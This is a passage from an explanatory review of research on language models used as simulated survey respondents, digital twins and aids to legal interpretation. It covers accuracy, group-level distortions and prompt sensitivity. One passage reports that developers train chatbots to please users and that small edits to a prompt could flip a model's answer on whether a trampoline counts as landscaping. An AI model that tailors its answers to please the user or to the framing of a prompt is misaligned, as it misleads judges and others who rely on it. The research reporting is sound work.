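Some comparisons are more positive about overall results. Chen and colleagues tested four models on 10 attitude questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 value questions from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries in their data. They found that the models reproduced the overall distributions reasonably well, but objected to how the models represented individuals and differences between groups.

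### Why familiar, polarised questions are easiest

Answers to questions about Trump are easy for a model to predict for two reasons that are hard to separate. Pollsters have published thousands of results about him, so a model's training data contain something close to the answer. His approval also depends mostly on party. According to Morris and colleagues, party identification, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and the generic ballot. Once the persona includes those facts, little remains to predict, and an ordinary statistical model would probably do well too.

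Neither advantage applies to a question such as whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders can put up more homes. In Verasight's first experiment, GPT-4o-mini received the demographic traits and party of 1,500 real respondents. Its estimate of Trump's approval was off by about four points, but on zoning it put the wrong side in the lead. The Venezuela question was even harder because the American operation there took place after the model's training. Whether someone has heard of an event also depends on how closely they follow the news, which is hard to predict from party membership.

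Evidence from Taiwan supports the importance of party, with some complications. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after the 2024 elections. Three language models received each person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, along with the overall distribution of answers in the population, and predicted the person's answers to 14 other questions. The table shows how often the predictions were exactly right for five of those 14 questions, averaged over the three models. The random forest is a conventional statistical model that Ku and colleagues trained on other respondents' answers to the same questions.

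| Question | Language models | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| Whether the government handled COVID-19 well | 62.7% | 65.8% |
| Economic outlook for the next year | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| Liking for a presidential candidate, Hou Yu-ih | 24.7% | 33.4% |
| Independence from or unification with China | 23.3% | 56.1% |

Ku and colleagues attribute the order to how closely each attitude follows party. That fits the top of the table, but feelings about a candidate surely follow party too. The last two questions used scales from 0 to 10, where an exact match is much harder than on a four-option scale.

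The length of the scale cannot explain the result on independence, because the random forest did far better with the same scale. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on the most sensitive question in Taiwanese politics. But two of the three models gave answers that were more spread out than the real ones, whereas hedging should have clustered them near the middle. The cause remains unclear, but the result shows that models can do badly on a politically divisive question even when the persona includes closely related attitudes.

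However, GPT-4's predictions remained accurate for the unpublished experiments in Ashokkumar and colleagues' archive, which were new to the model. Perhaps general knowledge about what persuades people carries over to new messages more readily than knowledge about how many people hold an opinion.

### Errors for particular groups

An accurate total can hide large errors in the groups that make it up. Suppose a country has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 30% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans support a policy. The table adds two invented silicon samples.

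| | Democrats | Republicans | Whole country | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 30% | 70% | 50% | 40 points |
| Exaggerated sample | 10% | 90% | 50% | 80 points |
| Compressed sample | 45% | 55% | 50% | 10 points |

Both samples match the national figure exactly, but a campaign would give up on Republicans who oppose the policy if it used the exaggerated sample, and would hardly notice that the issue divides the parties if it used the compressed one.

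Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the Pew report, concludes that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Chen and colleagues also found exaggerated group differences. In one of their comparisons, political outlook accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but as much as 67% in the simulated answers. The models inflated gaps between groups by a factor of two to four.

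Chen and colleagues then looked at how this would affect a business decision. A team relying on the models to find the group most worth targeting would have chosen the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases. In up to 41% of cases on the cross-cultural questions, the models' answers showed a division between groups that did not exist among real people. More capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one, and often more.

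In Verasight's tests the error was usually in the opposite direction. THESEUS's estimates for both parties were too close to an even split, making Republicans not conservative enough and Democrats not liberal enough. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, all far above the 6.6 points for the whole sample. The Senate forecasts also made demographic divides too small, though they got the direction of most of them right, with a correlation of .79 against estimates from a large voter survey. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

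This disagreement may come partly from how researchers collect the answers. If a model correctly estimates that 70% of Republicans support a policy but returns the most likely answer for each persona, all the simulated Republicans will support it. THESEUS instead averaged probabilities, so a model whose probabilities were too close to even for each person would make each party look too moderate. THESEUS also used separate statistical models to fill in each persona's party, ideology and past vote, which could have produced people with unusually mixed politics. The method of collecting answers is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because Chen and colleagues used both single answers and probabilities.

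The studies also disagree about which groups models estimate least accurately. Smith reports that estimates for Republicans and Black adults are especially prone to error. Bickley reports that in Ashokkumar and colleagues' experiments, predictions were more accurate for white and Republican samples. Both findings about Republicans could be true, since one concerns what they think and the other how much a message moves them. Errors for Black respondents recur more consistently. In Verasight's first experiment, estimates for Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average, and errors reached 30 points in some small groups.

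Supporters of synthetic surveys often say that a main advantage is access to rare kinds of respondents, so Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) included such people in their tests. The models did better than random guessing. But for every issue and model, Kennedy and colleagues judged the errors, both for individuals and for overall results, likely to be too large for marketers or public officials to accept.

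More detailed personas do not necessarily solve the problem, and a persona's content seems to matter more than its length. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* compared predictions for demographic groups and found that personas inferred from behaviour in an unrelated domain rarely did better than a prompt containing a single attribute. One reason was that the inference often assigned people the wrong demographic traits. Personas based on answers to related survey questions performed better, and they improved as the researchers added questions.

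*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that simulated publics were more polarised than real ones and varied too little within each party. Giving simulated members of the same party stable differences corrected this, but adding random variation to their answers did not. Although the method matches group patterns, the paper warns against using a simulated public in place of a survey to draw conclusions about society.

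### Missing answers and changing models

Simulated respondents almost never say that they don't know. FlowingData, a website about data and statistics, quotes Verasight's finding that about 3% of people gave this answer on the political questions in its first experiment, while the models hardly ever did. The omission matters little for presidential approval, but on an obscure subject it can make opinion look far more settled than it is. If 40% of people support a zoning reform, 30% oppose it and 30% have no view, a simulated sample that leaves out the last group but is otherwise accurate will show a majority of 57% to 43%. The zoning question in Verasight's experiment produced essentially no "don't know" answers.

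Simulated respondents also leave out other answers. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* examined questions that let people tick several options. Some options attracted more than 5% of human respondents but fewer than 1% of simulated ones. Morris and colleagues left this type of question out of their main analysis because the results were so poor. A company that uses a silicon sample to look for minor complaints about a product could easily miss them.

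The results also depend on the model. Across the models in Verasight's first experiment, errors on Trump's approval and the generic ballot ranged from 4 to 23 points. A later or larger model is not reliably better. For its second experiment, Verasight switched to GPT-5 and added voting history, an attitude towards tariffs and step-by-step reasoning. The estimate of the generic ballot improved, but the estimate of Trump's approval got worse. Because several things changed at once, this does not show that GPT-5 itself caused the worse estimate.

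A company that runs only one model will not see how much its results depend on that choice. Bickley points to another problem, that providers can change or withdraw commercial models without notice. Another researcher may then be unable to repeat the study, and a firm tracking opinion monthly could mistake a model update for a change in public opinion.

### The respondent coverage gap

Simulated respondents can match the correct percentages on every question and still give unrealistic combinations of answers. Kumagae and Kaneko designed the respondent coverage gap to check these combinations. The measure treats each person's full set of answers as a point.

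The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers over all questions. For each real person, the researchers find the smallest distance to anyone in the silicon sample. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which is the value that 95% of people fall at or below. This focuses on the people whom the sample represents worst, without letting a single eccentric decide the result. Since real people also differ from one another, the researchers divide by the same quantity calculated among the humans:

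respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(each human to the nearest simulated respondent) ÷ d₉₅(each human to the nearest other human)

If the two distances are 0.25 and 0.20, the gap is 1.25. A value of 1 means the silicon sample covers the real people as well as another human sample of the same size would. Higher values mean some real people are further from any simulated counterpart.

Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from each of two surveys of people in the United States, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They divided respondents into demographic groups, such as women in their thirties, and had six language models generate 100 respondents for each group. For comparison, they built simple statistical generators from the human answers. The marginals baseline draws each answer independently from the group's real distribution for that question. The copula baseline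 uses the same distributions but also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are related. A third generator mixes two types of respondent, each with its own distributions.

| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Copula baseline | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Mixture of two types | 1.105 | 1.143 |
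| Six language models, after correcting the percentages | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |
| Marginals baseline | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models, uncorrected | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |

In the main test, every model did worse than the marginals baseline, which draws each answer independently and so can produce a fervent churchgoer who considers religion unimportant. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers fitted the baselines to the same people they used for scoring. Correcting the models' percentages for each question gives a better idea of what they contribute. All six corrected models did slightly better than independent draws, so their combinations of answers contain some real information. But they fell well short of the copula baseline, which captures only how pairs of answers go together.

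Kumagae and Kaneko also prove why the marginals baseline can get a nearly perfect score on an aggregate correlation measure. Shuffling each question's answers among the members of a demographic group leaves the score unchanged, even though it separates answers that came from the same respondent. The baseline scores well because the measure reflects patterns across groups, not merely because survey answers are weakly correlated.

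A companion measure, the off-support ratio, helps distinguish two ways that models can fail to cover a population. It reverses the first distance, measuring from each simulated respondent to the nearest human, and keeps the same denominator. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.722 on the World Values Survey. Its simulated people were unusually close to real ones, but they clustered around typical profiles and left others uncovered. Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.213 on the election survey, so some of its respondents were further from any real person than real people usually are from each other. Raising the temperature probably wouldn't fix either problem. Increasing it from 0.1 to 1.5 changed the coverage gap by at most 0.033 within any model, while the off-support ratio rose.

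Simulating more respondents helps, but slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 humans, the marginals baseline reached 1.003 on a subset of the World Values Survey groups, while the three language models tested at that size were still between 1.094 and 1.130. Extending the trend suggests the models would need roughly 500,000 to 700,000 simulated respondents per group to reach 1, though Kumagae and Kaneko treat those figures only as an indication of scale.

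Better prompts and stronger models also narrowed the coverage gap. In the main test, each model saw at most three of the simulated person's earlier answers before the next question. Supplying all of them reduced the gap for all six models on both surveys, and in two of the twelve cases brought it significantly below the marginals baseline. On the election survey, the more capable GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had gaps slightly below that baseline. No setting brought any model's gap down to the copula's. But building a copula requires real answers to the same questions, so it cannot replace a survey that nobody has conducted.

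## Standing in for one particular person

The most favourable evidence for digital twins comes from the study based on two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The version that reported a normalised accuracy of 83% used GPT-4o. In the newest version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues repeated the work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the scores rose.

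A program with a synthetic voice conducted the interviews. It asked each person 99 scripted questions, mostly taken from the American Voices Project, a large interview study, and about 80 follow-up questions. Each participant's answers came to about 6,500 words, on subjects from childhood and work to health, religion and the police. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

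The table shows how often the twins chose the same option as the person on 150 survey questions. When a persona included survey answers, Park and colleagues removed the person's answer to the question being predicted.

| Basis of the prediction | Exact matches | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
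| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Twins given only demographics barely beat a rule that gives everyone the most common answer, so their 76% is almost no evidence that they can imitate a particular person. Using either the interviews or the survey answers closed about half the gap between that rule and the consistency of people's own answers, and using both closed about two-thirds.

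To find out where the gain came from, Park and colleagues had Claude read 200 of the transcripts. The interview stated the person's answer to about 10% of the survey questions and implied it for another 31%. For instance, someone who has been on disability for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work. The transcripts stated or implied 70% of the answers about facts of people's lives, but only 26% of those about their political attitudes. Even on questions that the transcript did not cover, interview twins were about 5 points more accurate than demographic twins. The interviews may also be longer than necessary at two hours, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript.

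Interviews and survey answers also improved predictions of personality. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average error for a trait was 0.65 with demographics, the same as predicting the sample mean for everyone, and 0.47 with both interviews and survey answers. People's own scores two weeks apart differed by 0.30. The simulated sample as a whole also became more realistic, though it was still clearly flawed. The spread of its survey answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread, and the median factor by which it exaggerated the effects in the five experiments fell from eight to about five. Predictions of choices in the games did not improve.

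Three of the authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. They have not released the interviews publicly, partly for privacy, so outsiders cannot easily rebuild the most important twins, which are based on those interviews.

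### New questions for people with long records

Twin-2K-500 is public, which makes it much easier to test independently. Its participants answered the roughly 500 questions in four waves, taking nearly two and a half hours on average. Of these questions, 279 came from personality tests, 85 measured cognitive abilities, 48 came from experiments on biases in judgement, 40 concerned prices, 34 measured economic preferences such as attitudes to risk, and 14 were demographic. The fourth wave repeated 88 earlier questions.

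Peng and colleagues invited these participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The 23 co-authors chose subjects from their own fields, including hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. The studies measured 164 outcomes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received each person's record, about 128,000 characters long, and answered as that person. This was a harder test than predicting one part of a survey from the rest, because nobody had designed the original record with these questions in mind.

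| Persona | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (GPT-4.1's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, a difference that chance could easily produce. But it improved the correlation, so the twins became somewhat better at predicting which participants would give higher answers than others. Still, a correlation of 0.2 is weak, about the same as between height and intelligence. Even the model without a persona had a correlation slightly above zero, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version.

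Peng and colleagues also measured how far the twins had moved from generic answers. With all scales converted to run from 0 to 1, a full-record twin's answers differed on average by 0.252 from the real person's, by 0.175 from those GPT-4.1 gave without a persona, and by 0.132 from those of a twin with demographics alone. This comparison is a little harsh, since human answers contain noise that no model can predict, and two sets of model predictions would probably be close to each other even if both were good. Still, adding hundreds of answers to the demographics changed the predictions surprisingly little.

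Correlations were higher for outcomes that concerned cognitive skills, personality or people's dealings with technology, and lower for politics and for questions where one answer would make a person look better than another. The twins' answers were also biased in some areas. For example, they were more favorable to hiring by algorithm than the answers of the people the twins represented, and expressed a stronger belief that others are fair and trustworthy.

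Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, but the highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at temperature zero.

Two results cast doubt on tests that use famous experiments. People tend to keep an option that someone has already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic version, so success there is poor evidence that the model can predict behaviour.

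The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found similar gaps in their demographic twins, but using interviews and survey answers together narrowed the education gap from 6.9 points to 2.7. The people whose twins were least accurate also tended to change their own answers most between the two occasions. Some of the gap in the 19 studies may therefore come from less consistent answers, not only from the model representing some groups badly.

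### How much of the person is missing

In Twin-2K-500, 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations was stable, so a low correlation matters more than it would if their answers were mostly noise. Only 6.4 percentage points of this stable variance came from people's general tendency to answer high or low. The other 54.8 came from question-specific differences.

Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini's predictions recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part, so most of what the model missed was real and, in principle, predictable.

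In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, longer personas improved predictions, but from a very low base. Predictions without a persona accounted for 0.10% of the variation in people's deviations, compared with 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. None of the other models or prompts that Ahn and colleagues scored on these studies did better.

A conventional regression on the same records reached 9.00% for the 19 studies and 15.35% for Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language models. Although the regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question, its results show that the records contained about two to three times as much usable information as the models extracted.

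How well a model predicts a person's answers seems to depend heavily on what the person's record covers. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for particular policies, the question-specific differences that GPT-4.1-mini recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions outside that task, they accounted for 0.4%, although people's answers were about equally stable in both sets. The record includes party and political ideology, which probably helped with the policy questions. Ahn and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from this comparison whether the records lacked information on the other questions or the model failed to use it.

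Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, made answers vary more, but the added variation had little to do with the individuals being simulated. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Twin-2K-500 answers, which raised the spread of its answers in the 19 studies from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the question-specific differences it recovered fell from 4.31% of the variance to 1.71%, and its item means moved further from the human ones. On the Twin-2K-500 questions, that share fell from 5.67% to 0.52% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini.

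Fine-tuned models can also do well only on studies they were trained on. Ahn and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. It accounted for 7.57% of the variation in deviations in those experiments but only 0.73% in 40 others, compared with 1.77% for an ordinary GPT-4o-mini.

Park and colleagues had better results. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions. Its accuracy for new people rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the highest in their study. Because the training data included answers to the target questions, a company could use this method for a questionnaire it runs repeatedly, but not for a question nobody has asked before.

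### Over-determination by the persona

Suchecki and Florès propose a reason that simulated answers can look plausible for a type of person and still miss the individual. In their study of 14,000 Europeans, they used regression to predict people's answers to each of the 15 attitude questions from the 31 facts in the persona, most of them personal values. They then did the same for the models' answers.

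To compare people and models on one scale, they multiplied the share of variance that the facts could predict by the relative spread of the answers:

explained variance = R² × variance of the model's answers ÷ variance of the human answers

A value of 1 therefore equals all the variation among real people on that question.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
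| Variance left unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The persona accounted for 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. People with the same profile still differ widely because of experiences and opinions that the profile does not record, but the models' answers for a given profile were much more uniform.

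For someone who knows only the 31 facts about a person, the best guess is the average answer of people who share those facts. Such guesses would be completely predictable from the persona, so predictability alone is not a fault in a forecast. But their variance would be only about 0.192 of the variance of human answers. The models' guesses varied far more than that, so they differed more between personas than the facts justified.

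The correlations with the real individuals support this reading. They averaged 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for the regression trained on human answers. A real stranger with the same profile would do worse than all three, because the answers of two people who share only what the profile predicts should correlate at about 0.19, the share of variance that the profile explains. A model given only the profile therefore cannot produce answers that are both as varied as real people's and as accurate as possible for each person, since the extra variety would have to be guesswork. This may partly explain why fine-tuning widened the spread of answers but made individual predictions worse.

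Much of the excess came from persona facts that closely resembled the question. One question asked whether obedience is among the most important things for children to learn, and the persona included how much the person valued following rules. That fact accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers. The variation due to the whole persona was 1.22 times the total variation among real people. On personal responsibility for climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation for GPT-5-mini and 54% for Gemini, but 25% for people, whose answers were best predicted by their country.

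The same shift appeared across the 15 questions. Country accounted for 32% of the predictable part of human answers, compared with 14% for Gemini and 9% for GPT-5-mini. Personal values accounted for 37% in humans, 53% in Gemini and 70% in GPT-5-mini. The models seem to rely on the fact closest in meaning to the question and give too little weight to facts whose influence is less obvious. Interest in politics was an exception. GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 89% of personas, compared with 33% of people, so hardly any variation remained for the persona to explain.

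If the same few values shape many answers, those answers will rise and fall together. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns the 15 answers contain:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² ÷ Σλ²

Each λ is an eigenvalue of the table of correlations between the questions, and measures how much variation lies along one independent pattern. The measure would be 15 for fifteen unrelated questions and 1 for questions that all moved together. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The models had no access to their earlier answers, so they could not have been matching new answers to them.

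Asking the same twin several times restores little of the missing variety. Suchecki and Florès put every question to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas. Any two answers from the same persona to the same question matched 70.5% of the time. The variation between repeated answers was only 12% as large as the variation among people that the persona leaves unexplained. It was also random, whereas people's differences are partly stable. If a woman distrusts her council because of a dispute over a fence that her persona does not mention, repeating the prompt will not recover that opinion.

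Human inconsistency probably explains some of the gap in predictability between people's answers and a model's, but not most of it. Measurement error would make human answers harder to predict even if the model used the persona perfectly. Suchecki and Florès calculate that, for a typical question, noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the human variation to explain the whole gap. In Twin-2K-500, which used other questions, noise made up 39% of people's deviations.

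### What happens when the strongest cues disappear

A regression can show that a persona fact is correlated with an answer, but not that the model relied on the fact. Suchecki and Florès therefore ran an experiment on 1,000 of the personas with GPT-5-mini. For each question, they identified the three facts that had contributed most to the model's earlier answers. For life satisfaction, these were feelings about household income, health and main activity.

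The model then answered each question with the complete persona, with a version that left out the three lines, and with a version that kept the lines but replaced their values with "not recorded". The third version showed whether any change came from the lost information or from the shorter prompt.

Removing the facts cut the variance explained by the persona from 0.427 to 0.230 when their lines were deleted, and to 0.219 when the lines instead read "not recorded". The similar results suggest that prompt length explains little of the drop. More than half of the individual answers changed, compared with about 30% when the model received the same prompt twice.

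The model also made more use of the other 28 facts. On their own, they explained 0.184 of the human variance when the persona was complete and 0.230 when the three lines were removed, which recovered about 19% of the lost contribution. In a related test that removed only the most influential fact, the next-ranked fact took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. Suchecki and Florès compare this to a judge who works through a short list of cues and moves to the next when one is missing.

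A sensible forecaster would make less extreme predictions with less information, and to some extent GPT-5-mini did. The most common option's share of answers rose from 45% to 55%. On life satisfaction, only about a tenth of the variation due to the persona remained. But on two questions about immigration, that variation grew, as the model's answers began to depend on how much the person liked trying new things.

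Suchecki and Florès rightly object that the model answered as firmly as before and gave no sign that anything was missing, but the prompt told it to return only one of the listed options, so it had little opportunity to express doubt. The prompt may also have increased the influence of personal values by always listing them last, just before the question. Both models were of the lighter, cheaper kind, and the masking experiment used only one of them. The 31 short facts also provide much less information than a two-hour interview.

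### Whether the results conflict

Studies of digital twins disagree partly because they use different measures. Toubia and colleagues, who created Twin-2K-500, reported good results for their twins, while Peng and colleagues, a team that includes Toubia, reported poor results for twins of the same people. Ahn and colleagues point out that the first study measured accuracy and the second emphasised correlations across people, so both results can be correct.

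That does not account for the interview study's results. Its twins built from both interviews and survey answers beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 points, whereas the Twin-2K-500 twins did worse than the item mean. Park and colleagues also ran versions of Peng and colleagues' tests on their own twins. Twins built from both interviews and survey answers gave the same answer as the real person 73% of the time and the same answer as a model without a persona 64% of the time. Demographic twins matched the real person 61% of the time and the model without a persona 75% of the time.

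The correlations differ as well. On survey questions with ordered options, the twins with both records had an estimated correlation of 0.64 with people's answers, compared with 0.76 between people's own answers two weeks apart. These figures estimate the relationship between the attitudes behind the answers, so they tend to be higher than ordinary correlations, but the difference from 0.2 is too large for the formula to explain.

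A better model explains at most part of the difference. Interviews already had a nine-point advantage over demographics in the earlier version of the interview study, which used GPT-4o. In the 19 studies, models newer than GPT-4.1 did not fix the twins' poor performance.

The more likely explanation is how closely the record relates to the question. When a twin in the interview study predicted someone's opinion of sex before marriage, the survey record it used could include that person's opinion of sex between young teenagers. Claude classified about 55% of the answers to be predicted as stated or implied by the person's other survey answers. Personality and reasoning tests help much less with a new question about hiring algorithms. The results from the games also fit this explanation, since the interviews gave grounds for inferring only 5.5% of people's choices and did not improve the predictions.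 The difference in results between policy questions and other questions in Twin-2K-500 fits too, since the people, records and model were the same for both.

Other differences could still contribute. The General Social Survey has been running for decades, and a model may have learned from published results which answers to its questions tend to occur together. A cleaner test would ask the same new questions of twins built from each kind of record.

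Richer records also reduce over-determination without removing it. In the interview study, correlations between different survey questions were 2.8 times as strong for the demographic twins as for real people, and 1.7 times as strong for the twins with both records. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and first round of surveys and experiments. They recommend collecting such records only when they cover the subject of the later questions, and say that an interview about fashion would not be worth the cost for predicting how someone exercises.

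## Interpreting and deciding on someone's behalf

A survey can still be useful despite some wrong answers, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel when researchers average over many people. But when a model makes a judgment on one person's behalf, that person bears the full consequences of a mistake, such as misjudging whether an insurance policy covers an accident or whether an unconscious woman would want a ventilator.

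Accuracy also justifies less here than it does in research, because correctly predicting someone's wishes does not give anyone the right to act on them. After forty years of marriage, a man might predict his wife's vote almost perfectly, but that would not entitle him to cast it for her. A delegate's authority has to come from something else, usually the person's consent or a law that says who decides when the person can't.

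### The ordinary meaning of legal texts

American judges often read a contract or statute according to its ordinary meaning, which is what an ordinary English speaker would take the words to mean. The correct reading is therefore, by definition, the one people in general would give.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, suggested that judges consider consulting language models about the ordinary meaning of words. James Snell, a landscaper, had installed an in-ground trampoline. A girl fell from it, the owner sued, and Snell's insurer refused to pay because the policy covered only "landscaping". Both sides disputed the ordinary meaning of that word, according to Newsom's opinion, which is reprinted in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024). Newsom asked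 ChatGPT what "landscaping" meant and whether it included installing such a trampoline, and ChatGPT replied that it could. Despite EDRM's headline, that answer did not decide the case. Colorado Lawyer (2026) explains that Snell lost because his insurance application had denied that he did any construction of recreational or playground equipment.

Newsom went further in *United States v. Deleon* (Eleventh Circuit, 2024), a case about a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. Sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a robber who "physically restrained" a victim. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of that phrase, ten times each in separate chats, and printed all 30 answers. The wording varied, but tangible force, through bodily contact or an object, was consistently part of the definition. Newsom agreed with that reading, under which pointing a gun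 would not be enough, but voted to uphold the longer sentence because he was bound by the court's earlier decisions.

Newsom argues that models' training data, which run from novels to comment threads, should reflect how ordinary people use words. Models can also explain whole phrases, whereas dictionaries mostly define single words. Newsom was at first alarmed that Claude answered the same question in two slightly different ways, but came to see this as a strength, because a survey of every American would also produce varied answers around a common core, which would be the ordinary meaning. Newsom wants models only as an aid alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools. A note by the Australian Taxation Office quotes the phrase "additional datapoints".

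The comparison with a survey is the weakest part of this argument. The variation among thirty answers from three models comes largely from the models' sampling settings, not from differences among thirty speakers. In the study of 14,000 Europeans, asking a model the same question repeatedly restored little of the variety found among real people. Agreement on a definition may also not settle the dispute. Lee and Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's landscaping question 100 times. It gave a plain yes 68 times, said 18 times that the trampoline could count but not in the traditional sense, and attached conditions 14 times.

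Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, argue that judges should not ask chatbots what legal texts mean. In their view, training data do not simply record natural language use, and developers train chatbots to please users as well as to inform them. They also tried to change a model's answer with innocent-looking edits to the prompt. Ministral-8B, a small open model, first described installing an in-ground trampoline as a landscaping project. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", it answered that such work was not typically landscaping. The experiment shows that a judge or lawyer could manipulate a model this way. It does not show how often wording matters, because they tested only this model, took one answer per prompt and looked for wordings that would change the result.

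*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Not ready for the bench*) tested more systematically whether rewording a question changes a model's verdict. The study put 138 invented insurance disputes, each also judged by an average of about 30 Americans, to 15 models. Each dispute was presented in nine wordings that asked for the same decision, such as "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" and a version that asked whether the model disagreed that John was not covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of dispute and model produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. Three models gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes under the plainest wording, so they were evidently not responding to the facts.

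These figures probably exaggerate the problem for anyone using a current chatbot. Most of the models were small, and several had not been trained to follow instructions. Some of the wordings also contain double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict under every wording on only five of the 138 disputes, but it gave the same verdict under at least seven wordings on 125 of them.

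Agreement with people was harder to achieve. At its best, GPT-4 matched the human majority on 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always answering that the policy pays. The 83% is inflated because Purushothama and colleagues used the human answers to set the cutoff that turned GPT-4's probabilities into verdicts. In one dispute, a sculptor fills an upstairs bath with paint, the bath cracks, and paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought the insurer should pay, but GPT-4 strongly favoured payment.

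Newer models are less sensitive to wording. In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording but still did not agree closely with people. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones but sometimes give an implausible yes or no. Rewording the question will therefore expose fewer of the remaining errors. Deciding whole cases may be harder still. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested the leading models of the time on 500 hard questions drawn from real cases. Even at temperature zero, the models sometimes changed their answer about which side should win when asked the identical question again.

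Supporters reply that courts make mistakes too. Martínez, whose work Purushothama and colleagues discuss, used disputes from real American cases and found that GPT-4 gave the same answer as most laypeople in 78% of them. Martínez concluded that models can track the public's understanding at least as well as courts do. If so, a judge who ignores them may be using a worse guide to ordinary meaning. But judges differ in the mistakes they make, and higher courts can correct them, whereas a single popular model could repeat the same mistake in every courtroom that uses it.

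Kruse (2026) proposes simulating a survey instead of asking for a definition. GPT-4o played the 2,835 participants in a 2020 study of what people count as a vehicle, and its answers did not differ significantly from theirs. This does not show that the answers were the same, and GPT-4o may already have learned about the study, which was published years earlier. A simulated survey still improves on Newsom's question because it can show that ordinary speakers are divided.

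Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein (2026) conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Waldon and colleagues would let a judge ask a model for arguments on both sides and check each one. That seems sound, because a judge can evaluate an argument more easily than a verdict given without reasons. Some judges already use models for more than this. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia's appeals court used a model to test whether it is common knowledge that a dog will suffer if shut in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat.

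### Choices for patients who cannot speak

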